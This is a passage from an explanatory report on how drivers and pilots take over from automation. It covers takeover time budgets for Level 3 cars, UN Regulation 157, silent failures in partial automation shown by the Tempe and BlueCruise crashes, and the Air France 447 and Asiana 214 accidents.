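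Surprisingly, drivers who had been playing Tetris kept steadily to their lane from the start, but after drives without the game they took several seconds to settle, and up to 25 seconds after the short notice. The game may have kept them alert, or drivers with nothing to do may have turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off early, so that the car was already off course when they were given control.

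The experiment can't show how much of the extra time was useful, because it tested no times between 5 and 50 seconds. It does suggest that a few seconds are enough for drivers to keep a car on the road in easy conditions, but that more time helps them choose a suitable speed.

### How large a buffer

Designers also have to decide how large to make the takeover buffer. The 100 articles that Liang and colleagues reviewed include ten experiments that recommended a time budget and also reported how long drivers took to respond. Averaged over the ten, the budget divides as follows:

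2.65 seconds (takeover time) + 6.00 seconds (takeover buffer) = 8.65 seconds

On these figures, more than two-thirds of the time budget comes after the driver has begun to act. That seems reasonable, since turning the wheel by 2 degrees is only the start of a lane change.

The six-second buffer is uncertain because it depends on which budgets the researchers tested. In six of the ten experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried, and in two others they had tried only one. Some of them might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets. But one experiment, with a recommendation of 15 seconds, raises the average, and without it the buffer would be 5.3 seconds. The experiments also had different aims. One was designed to find a budget that was safe without wasting time, and the result was 10 seconds. Another, not among the ten, found that older people preferred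 45 seconds to 15.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an upside-down U as drivers get more time to take over. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time makes the takeover safer and more comfortable until the driver has all she can use. Beyond that, outcomes slowly get worse, because the takeover becomes inefficient and a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm.

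The curve is still a hypothesis, as nobody has measured the whole of it. The evidence for the rising side is good. The falling side depends heavily on what counts as an outcome, since Liang and colleagues include the driver's satisfaction and expect safety to stay high after the peak. Annoying a driver with an early request is much less serious than making her panic with a late one. A more worrying possibility is that she will take an early request for a false alarm. If it comes 45 seconds before the cones, she may look up, see an empty road and go back to reading.

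### What is left at 130 km/h

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second. The table shows how far the car is from the limit of the automation when the request comes, and how much of that distance remains when the driver first acts. The figures are for the average, one-in-20 and one-in-100 drivers from the estimate above, with the car at a constant speed.

| Time budget | Distance at the request | Left after 2.7 s | Left after 5.3 s | Left after 7.4 s |
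|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 144 m | 47 m | None | None |
| 7 seconds | 253 m | 155 m | 61 m | None |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 264 m | 170 m | 94 m |

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. A good car braking as hard as it can on a dry road, at about 8 m/s², stops from 130 km/h in roughly 80 metres. At 4 m/s², which is firm but not violent braking, it needs 163 metres.

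Given four seconds, even the average driver can't stop in time and has to swerve. Given seven, the average driver can stop by braking fairly hard, but the driver who takes 5.3 seconds must change lanes within 61 metres, possibly without having looked for the van. Given ten, that driver can just stop at 4 m/s², but the one-in-100 driver can stop only by braking almost as hard as the car allows, while any vehicle behind her closes in.

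To give ten seconds' notice at this speed, the car has to recognise the closed lane from 361 metres away. If its sensors can't do that, it has to drive more slowly or get the information some other way. Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors, or messages from vehicles further ahead. The car can also gain time by braking gently as soon as it makes the request.

### A fixed budget or an adaptive one

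An engineer can easily test whether a car gives a fixed minimum notice, such as ten seconds, but it is far harder to test whether the car has correctly estimated how long a particular driver needs. Drivers can also learn what to expect from a fixed interval, and after a crash investigators can compare the car's log with the required minimum.

A fixed time budget ignores the factors that make takeover times vary. It would give the same notice to a driver who is already watching an empty road and to one who is holding a tablet in heavy traffic. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review found that seven seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

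An adaptive budget would give the second driver more time, but the car would have to predict her takeover time before it issues the request, using what it can detect about her and the road. The best model in the Delft simulator experiment had a typical error of about 1.1 seconds, which a six-second buffer would easily absorb. The dangerous errors are the rare large ones, such as mistaking a sleeping driver for one who is looking down. Liang and colleagues also point to a legal problem. The manufacturer may be to blame for a crash if the car allows too little time. If the car usually allows plenty, the manufacturer might blame the driver for responding late, and the driver might reply that the generous notice had made her complacent.

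Adapting the notice period is also of little use when the car detects an event late. The car can request a takeover well ahead of a motorway exit, but it can't give 15 seconds' notice of cones that it detected nine seconds away. The safest arrangement is probably a fixed minimum that the car may extend when the event is known early enough. A wrong prediction could then inconvenience the driver without reducing the minimum time she relies on.

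### The ten seconds in the UN regulation

United Nations Regulation No. 157 is the main international rule on how a Level 3 car hands control back to the driver. It has been in force since January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties to it. It first applied to speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, the car keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road. Within four seconds of the request, it must make the warning more insistent. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can take over at any point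 during the manoeuvre. If she doesn't, the automation switches off once the car has stopped, and she can't use it again until she has restarted the engine.

It is easy to mistake the ten seconds for a guaranteed time budget. For the budget itself the regulation requires only "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and the notice that a driver gets depends on the event. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means ten seconds of driving and nine of braking:

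361 m + 163 m = 524 m

At that speed, a car would cover the distance in about 14.5 seconds, so the driver would get at least that much notice. For an unplanned event, the car must request a handover as soon as it detects the problem, however close the problem is.

The driver in the opening example could therefore still get only nine seconds' notice of the cones, but the regulation makes the car responsible for driving until she takes over and requires it to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 120 km/h stops in 139 metres, less than half the distance to the cones.

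Having the car stop itself when the driver doesn't respond is a better answer to slow drivers than any number of seconds, because it doesn't depend on predicting how long they will take. But a car that can't change lanes safely may have to stop where it is, and a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind. In a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the car may start the manoeuvre at once, giving the driver very little notice, and the automation may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements.

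### Other rules

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection ends if they haven't taken control by the end of the transition period that follows a request to do so. The act doesn't fix the length of that period in seconds. It has to be long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and whoever approves the car has the hard task of deciding how long that is.

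In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet binding. The draft, provisionally Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July. The meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, the evidence it presents and how it monitors cars in use. This approach could allow an adaptive time budget, because a manufacturer could defend the budget with data from its own drivers, but it could also make budgets harder for outsiders to compare.

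China is preparing a national regulation based on the same global draft but with more detailed provisions. According to S&P Global, a market analysis company, mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. Keeping a hand on the wheel should shorten only the physical part of a takeover.

### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

Few drivers will receive these takeover requests in the near future, because the companies that brought Level 3 to market in Europe are withdrawing it. BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot system from the updated 7 Series in 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not high enough to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to remove Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS in the same year. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025, citing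 the cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited customer interest.

The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. The United Nations regulation allows 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into its own law, and few have. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving. None of the reasons S&P Global reports for the withdrawals concerns how well drivers take over, so the withdrawals are not evidence that the companies gave up because of the handover problem. Researchers will now have fewer real takeovers to study and will have to keep setting time budgets largely from simulators.

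Other carmakers, from China to North America, say they still intend to offer Level 3, and S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better software to make it more practical in the long run. S&P forecasts much faster growth until 2030 for advanced Level 2 systems, which need less hardware and leave the driver liable. BMW's version steers at up to 130 km/h while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and changes lanes when she confirms with a glance. If the car makes a mistake it doesn't detect, her time budget starts when she notices.

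## When no takeover request comes

A partially automated car can't issue a takeover request for a problem it hasn't detected. The supervising driver has to notice the problem, work out without a request that the car won't handle it, and then brake or steer. She can misjudge what the car will do even with a clear view of the road.

Suppose the driver in the opening example is supervising a Level 2 car at 120 km/h instead of reading, and sees the cones from 300 metres away. When her car comes up behind stopped traffic, it normally brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², which takes 185 metres from this speed. Until she is 185 metres from the cones, she can't tell from the car's behaviour whether it has detected them. If she brakes as hard as she can, at about 8 m/s², she needs 69 metres to stop. That leaves her 116 metres, or three and a half seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide to take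 over and press the brake pedal.

If she already knows that her car doesn't respond to cones, she doesn't need to wait to see what it does, so she has 231 metres, or nearly seven seconds. Knowing the automation's limits doubles her time to act, even though she sees nothing more on the road.

Some evidence suggests that drivers can use such knowledge. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of the automation. The drivers changed how they monitored as a predictable failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did at unpredictable failures. But all the drivers had the training, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of having a visible cue.

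### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

The most important study of silent failures is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

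The researchers tried reminders to supervise and explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. In terms of the three levels of situational awareness, they perceived the situation well enough but wrongly projected what the car would do. A SAGAT question about what the car would do in the next three seconds might have revealed the problem, but a question about what was in the lane probably would not have.

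This is strong evidence that watching the road is not enough. A camera would have classed these drivers as attentive until the moment they crashed. Telling them about the system's limits didn't solve the problem either, perhaps because they trusted half an hour of faultless driving more than a warning they had heard at the start.

The figure of 28% is less certain than the conclusion. With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, and some might sensibly prefer driving over a garbage bag to swerving around it. Looking still matters, since a driver who never sees the obstacle can't form any expectation about it.

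According to Victor and colleagues, designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists and needs an active driver. Both are harder than getting drivers to look ahead.

### Where supervising drivers look

Outside such experiments, many supervising drivers don't watch the road as closely as those on the test track. In the meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) combined 41 studies that compared partial automation with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total; 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. Vasta and Biondi expressed each difference relative to the spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

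Supervising automation seems to be about as mentally demanding as driving manually. The average difference in workload was 0.04, and road and simulator studies did not differ significantly. However, drivers who also had another task rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58. Automation may free some capacity that drivers notice only when they have a use for it.

When the automation was on, drivers looked less at areas relevant to driving and more at other areas, by 0.51. Again, road and simulator results did not differ significantly, although only six of the 17 groups of drivers were on real roads. Some of this shift may be harmless. Vasta and Biondi counted a wider spread of gaze as looking away from what matters, but a driver who no longer has to steer might scan more widely to look for hazards.

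The setting mattered much more for activities such as texting. In simulators, drivers did more of them with partial automation, by 0.76. On the road, the difference was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. The simulator figure comes from only three groups, and drivers in a simulator can't get hurt by looking at their phones, so it probably overstates what happens in traffic.

But the road average may understate the risk from regular users. In one of the road studies, drivers with experience of partial automation did more non-driving activities while using it, though drivers overall did not. In another, drivers handled their phones more only in the later part of the study. An average that includes many first-time users would hide such a change. There were also signs that studies with weak results on workload and non-driving activities had gone unpublished. The finding on glances showed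 no sign of this bias, so it is the most dependable of the three.

### Tempe, 2018

A crash investigation can sometimes establish what the driver and the automation had each detected in the last few seconds before the crash. One of the best-documented cases is that of an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself, but the operator in the driving seat had much the same job as a driver using partial automation.

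According to the 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

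The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The alert therefore sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact.

The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It said the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by the phone and failed to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them from becoming complacent.

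The failure was silent partly because of how Uber designed the system. For more than four seconds, the car had information that could have helped the operator, even if it was only that something it could not reliably classify was ahead. A warning then might have been one of many false alarms, but the actual alert came too late for anyone to use.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 involved production Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night without any braking or steering by the driver or the car. The NTSB investigated the crashes together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

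| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Time with a clear view of the stationary vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if a car ahead blocked the view |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, according to the car | 4 seconds on the centre screen, 1 second on the road | On the road throughout |
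| When the car detected the stationary vehicle | Unknown, because the recording failed | 0.4 seconds before impact |
| People killed | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

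The car's data contradict this. The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. His glances at the screen in the last five seconds were shorter, but even glances of that length can slow a driver's reactions. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 2.0 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. People are also most likely to miss a hazard in a short look at the road when hazards are rare. In another experiment, people who saw brief clips of traffic missed 57% of obvious hazards when only one clip in a hundred contained one.

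The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which the state presumes impairment. The car's camera system recorded her as looking at the road, but an image taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the system classified him as looking at the road every time.

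Neither driver's case clearly matches what happened on the test track, since probably neither was watching the stationary vehicle and waiting for the car to brake. Their beliefs about the automation still help to explain why they felt able to look elsewhere. The board attributed both drivers' distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise.

BlueCruise had a limit that a driver could hardly have learned from experience. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The restriction doesn't apply to a car that stops in view of the sensors, so a driver could see BlueCruise brake for stopping traffic many times and reasonably conclude that it brakes for stopped cars. The owner's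 manual warns that the cruise control does not prevent collisions but doesn't mention this restriction.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and according to the manual it works up to the car's top speed. But Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the confidence level for the stationary vehicle, based on the car's combined radar and camera data, was 0, and emergency braking required a level of 5.

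The NTSB's conclusion that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash is hard to accept. The San Antonio driver had owned his car from new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, which would have taught him how to operate BlueCruise and what it usually did, but not necessarily about a limit that he would rarely encounter and that the manual left out. The NTSB reported that it could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car.

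The board also listed contributing causes. In San Antonio, the car could not detect and respond to the stationary vehicle, and that vehicle was in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. In Philadelphia, the contributing causes were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise. Even with the speed-limiting system on, drivers could set a speed 20 mph over the limit.

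Ford replied, in a CNN report carried by KTVZ, that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That can be true of a silent failure, because a system may work exactly as designed and still not respond to a car in its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when the board announced its findings, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

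### What reminders and cameras can change

Ford's camera system alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds normally restarted the count. The San Antonio driver's glances restarted it three times in the last five seconds before the crash, and the system rated him as attentive. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

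Stricter systems exist. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, a system must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds. It must also warn when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds in any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road restarts that count. Such a system would probably have warned the San Antonio driver about his repeated glances. Euro NCAP also requires systems to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel, which might have caught the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require similar capabilities in all new cars with partial automation, and that Ford add them to its own cars.

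These changes are worthwhile because looking away is common and the meta-analysis shows that partial automation increases it. The test-track experiment also gives good reason to think that reminders bring drivers' eyes back to the road, but not that they correct what drivers expect the car to do. Even with a stricter camera, a driver who would have crashed while looking at a screen could still crash while looking at the obstacle. The camera would save many others, since most drivers on the test track did not crash, but these studies don't show how many.

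Ford's camera also monitors the driver only while BlueCruise is on, so it can't help someone who wrongly thinks the automation is driving. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes such a mistake in a Tesla. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's partial automation for years, assumed the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone. The car veered into oncoming traffic. Shanahan needed to know that the system was off, and an instruction to keep watching the road would not have told him that.

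Some systems also keep drivers involved by letting them steer together with the car and by holding the middle of the lane less exactly. Research that the NTSB cites found that this improved drivers' engagement, apparently because they could feel that the system was imperfect. It works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it would remove the main selling point of a hands-free system. Drivers may also learn that the steering needs help but still trust the car to brake.

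The other option is to rely less on the driver. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the emergency brakes must activate but need not prevent a collision. The NTSB estimates that if a car doing 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. Even if the driver never looked up, the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

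## Pilots taking over from automation

Airline pilots study their aircraft's automation in classrooms and simulators, take regular tests and work in pairs, whereas most drivers learn what their car's automation does by using it. The pilot flying controls the aircraft, by hand or through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments and checks the other pilot's actions. Yet trained crews, like drivers, can lose track of what is happening when they take over from the automation.

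Pilots in cruise usually have more time to take over than a driver approaching a closed lane, because there is nothing to hit for several miles. But they can't stop, and the aircraft may be near a limit when the autopilot disconnects. In the thin air at high altitude, the wings normally meet the air at an angle close to the one at which they stall and no longer produce enough lift. An airliner's automation also has many more modes than a car's, and a change in one part can change the mode of another.

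A sudden takeover can also cause startle and surprise. The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2018) defines startle as a physiological response, such as to a loud noise, and surprise as the response to an unexpected event. An alarm can startle a pilot who has heard it many times in training, while a silent mode change may cause surprise without startle when the aircraft does something unexpected.

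### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot switched off, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

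The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

| Time after disconnection | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts rolling to the right | The pilot flying takes control, steers left and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | Climbing | The pilot monitoring announces that they have lost the speeds |
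| 31 seconds | Above 37,000 feet; the left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | The pilot monitoring has asked several times for a descent |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 97 seconds | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 263 seconds | Hits the sea | |

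The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand display, which was in front of the pilot flying. The original fault was brief, but in under a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely.

Both pilots perceived that something was wrong with the speed readings. They may not have perceived the stall warning, since neither mentioned it and another alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The pilot monitoring missed the start of the climb while he was reading out fault messages. In an A330, one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving the control stick.

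Comprehension failed more clearly. Neither pilot connected the lost speeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither identified the stall. The flight computers normally prevent a stall, but they stopped doing so when they rejected the speed data. The pilot monitoring read out the message about this change, but the pilot flying may not have understood it. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust just before the stall warning and later said he had the impression of speed.

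The pilots also failed to project what the climb would do. The engines could not sustain such a steep climb at that altitude, so the aircraft gained height by losing speed. A rough calculation shows how much. If an aircraft flying at 240 metres per second climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) purely by trading speed for height, its new speed is:

√(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 914) ≈ 199 metres per second

The aircraft would lose about a sixth of its speed, not counting the extra drag from the wings meeting the air at a steeper angle.

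Poor awareness was not the only problem. The pilot flying began raising the nose within seconds of the disconnection, before anyone could have diagnosed the problem. The BEA attributes the size of this input to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice at hand-flying at high altitude. The aircraft was also losing speed when the pilots took over. The automation had just reduced power to slow it slightly, and the disconnection left the engines at 84% of their maximum rotation speed, when level flight needed 95%.

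Later, the pilot monitoring noticed the climb and pointed it out. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient to manage the situation for a short time. The pilot flying agreed to descend and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

The cockpit displays and warnings made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they showed no message about it. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to move the nose to follow a chosen path, disappeared and came back, sometimes indicating a nose-up input. The stall warning stopped when measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he then appears to have raised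 the nose, which silenced it.

Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise without crashing. They had not applied the procedure either, and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but they had stayed close to their original flight path. This suggests that a crew could survive without understanding the fault, as long as nobody pulled the aircraft into a climb. Keeping the pitch and thrust unchanged was probably more urgent than diagnosing the fault perfectly.

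The pilots died, so investigators could not ask them SAGAT questions, and the BEA calls many of its explanations possible rather than certain. But its conclusion that the crew did not understand the situation rests partly on what they said before the crash. When the captain returned, the pilot monitoring said that he didn't understand what was happening and that they had "tried everything".

### Asiana 214

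An alarm sounded when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, but on Asiana 214, a pilot took over control of the aircraft's speed without realizing it.

The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco on a clear morning in July 2013. The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flying hours, but he was still training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 hours. The pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor. The radio beam that normally shows pilots the correct descent path was out of service, so they had to judge more of the descent themselves.

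*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) retells the official investigation of a flight that was too high as it neared the runway. It gives a rule that pilots use to check their height, which is about 300 feet for each nautical mile to the runway. At six miles the aircraft should have been at about 1,800 feet, but it was at 2,600.

To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. He had already entered 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the automation raised the nose and added power to climb. He switched off the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Moving the levers put the autothrottle, Boeing's equivalent of autothrust, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. He thought the autothrottle was still controlling the speed, so neither he nor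 the automation was controlling it.

| Height | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 137 knots, exactly on target | Engines at idle; descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 was needed |
| 219 feet | About 130 knots | Four red lights by the runway show that the aircraft is too low |
| About 90 feet | About 110 knots | The pilot monitoring says "speed" and adds power |
| 39 feet | 103 knots | The control column shakes to warn of a stall |

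The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. According to early timings in the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB official offers new details on S.F plane crash* (2013), a crew member called for more speed seven seconds before impact, and the stall warning began three seconds after the call.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit, including a relief first officer who was observing, noticed the change to HOLD, which appeared in green letters on the display. They were also slow to notice the falling speed. William Bramble, one of the investigators, told a safety conference that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was low and the pilot flying took at least 24 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

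A brighter mode display might have helped the crew notice the word HOLD without correcting their misunderstanding of the autothrottle. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working" and would maintain a safe speed. It had a feature that activated it when the speed became too low, but the feature did not work in HOLD. Many other 777 pilots didn't know this. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not understand the feature on the 787, which has a similar autothrottle.

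Bramble attributes the slow detection to people looking where they expect to find something that matters. A pilot who is sure that the automation is holding the speed has little reason to check it, especially when busy with the descent. So the crew's mistaken comprehension probably caused their failure of perception, although the three levels are usually presented with perception first. The drivers who hit obstacles on the test track made a similar error about what the automation would do, but they were looking at the obstacle.

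The failure of projection is easiest to see at 500 feet, where a glance at the speed would have been reassuring. Cox, in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, writing as one of the investigators, says that 28 seconds passed between the speed dropping below 137 knots and the pilot monitoring adding power. Cox gives the speed at the end of the idle descent as 109 knots, so the average loss was:

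(137 − 109) ÷ 28 = 1 knot per second

At that rate, an aircraft at exactly the right speed would slow to 103 knots, where the stall warning began, in 34 seconds. A pilot needed to know that the speed was falling, or notice that the engines were at idle, to see that it would not stay correct.

Poor awareness of the autothrottle doesn't explain why Asiana 214 was too high, because the pilot flying chose the wrong mode after the approach had already gone wrong. Boeing's test pilots later tried the approach in a simulator from 5.4 miles out, where the aircraft had been 450 feet too high. They could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding the airline's limits on descent rate.

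The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* says that the crew realized at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too low and too slow, but didn't begin to abandon the landing until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for the decision. The pilot flying was also afraid of failing his training flight if the fourth glide-path light turned red. Both pilots were tired, which may have harmed their awareness as well as their decisions.

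The pilots' earlier choice to continue the approach was less unusual, since crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. At 500 feet, the airline's rules required the pilots to abandon the approach because of the descent rate and the idle engines.

The aircraft's design contributed too. The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at the same time, but the pilots turned them off one after the other, and they were never both off at once. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), Boeing had designed the aircraft's low-speed alert for cruise, where a crew has height to spare. On approach, the alert came too late because the engines needed time to build up power.

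A clearer takeover message might have helped the Air France crew, who knew they had control but not why. The Asiana crew needed to learn that they had control of the speed.

### What the accident counts show

Two accidents can show how crews lose awareness, but not how often they do. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the US government and the aviation industry, set up a group to study accidents and incidents in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's attitude (its tilt relative to the horizon) or energy (its combination of speed and height). The group finished its analysis in October 2011.

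The group studied 18 events. SKYbrary's *SE210* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, reports that nine involved limitations in crew performance. The group also found that alerts were ineffective at getting pilots to respond correctly to a hazard, which fits both accidents above. In six events described by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews, like the Asiana crew, failed to track or correct a developing loss of energy.

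*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) analysed 26 automation-related accidents and incidents. A US working group on flight deck automation also examined 26 accidents, chosen because the official reports mentioned problems in managing the flight path. From each report, the group coded how the event ended, for example in a loss of control, a collision with the ground or a touchdown off the runway. It coded other contributing factors separately, and an event could count under several of them.

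Wickens and colleagues cite accident reports of this kind as a sign that the problems found in laboratories also occur in real cockpits. The reports support that, but the counts can't show how common the problems are. Researchers chose these events because awareness, automation or the flight path had gone wrong, so the proportion with such a problem was bound to be high. Flights on which the crew takes over smoothly after the autopilot disconnects rarely lead to accident reports, and researchers would need to count those flights too to estimate the risk of a takeover. The working group concluded that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety for many years, even though pilots sometimes relied on them too much.

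### What pilots think about

Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead. In 2014, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler tested this with 18 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator using two levels of automation. The researchers interrupted the pilots to ask what they were thinking about.

| Thoughts about | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
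| The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |
| Anything else | 21% | 17% |

With more automation, the pilots spent much more of their time thinking about the wider flight, as designers would hope. The share of their thoughts that had nothing to do with flying hardly changed. That share depended more on how well the flight was going. It was 21% when everything went to plan and 7% when the pilots were having trouble.

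It seems reasonable for pilots to relax when nothing is wrong, and planning the next leg may be more useful than watching a steady altitude. But relaxing is dangerous because pilots can judge whether everything is going to plan only by what they have noticed. At 500 feet, for example, the Asiana crew had the correct speed and a nearly correct path. Asking pilots about their thoughts may also bring their attention back to the flight, so pilots on an ordinary flight could drift more than those who were asked.

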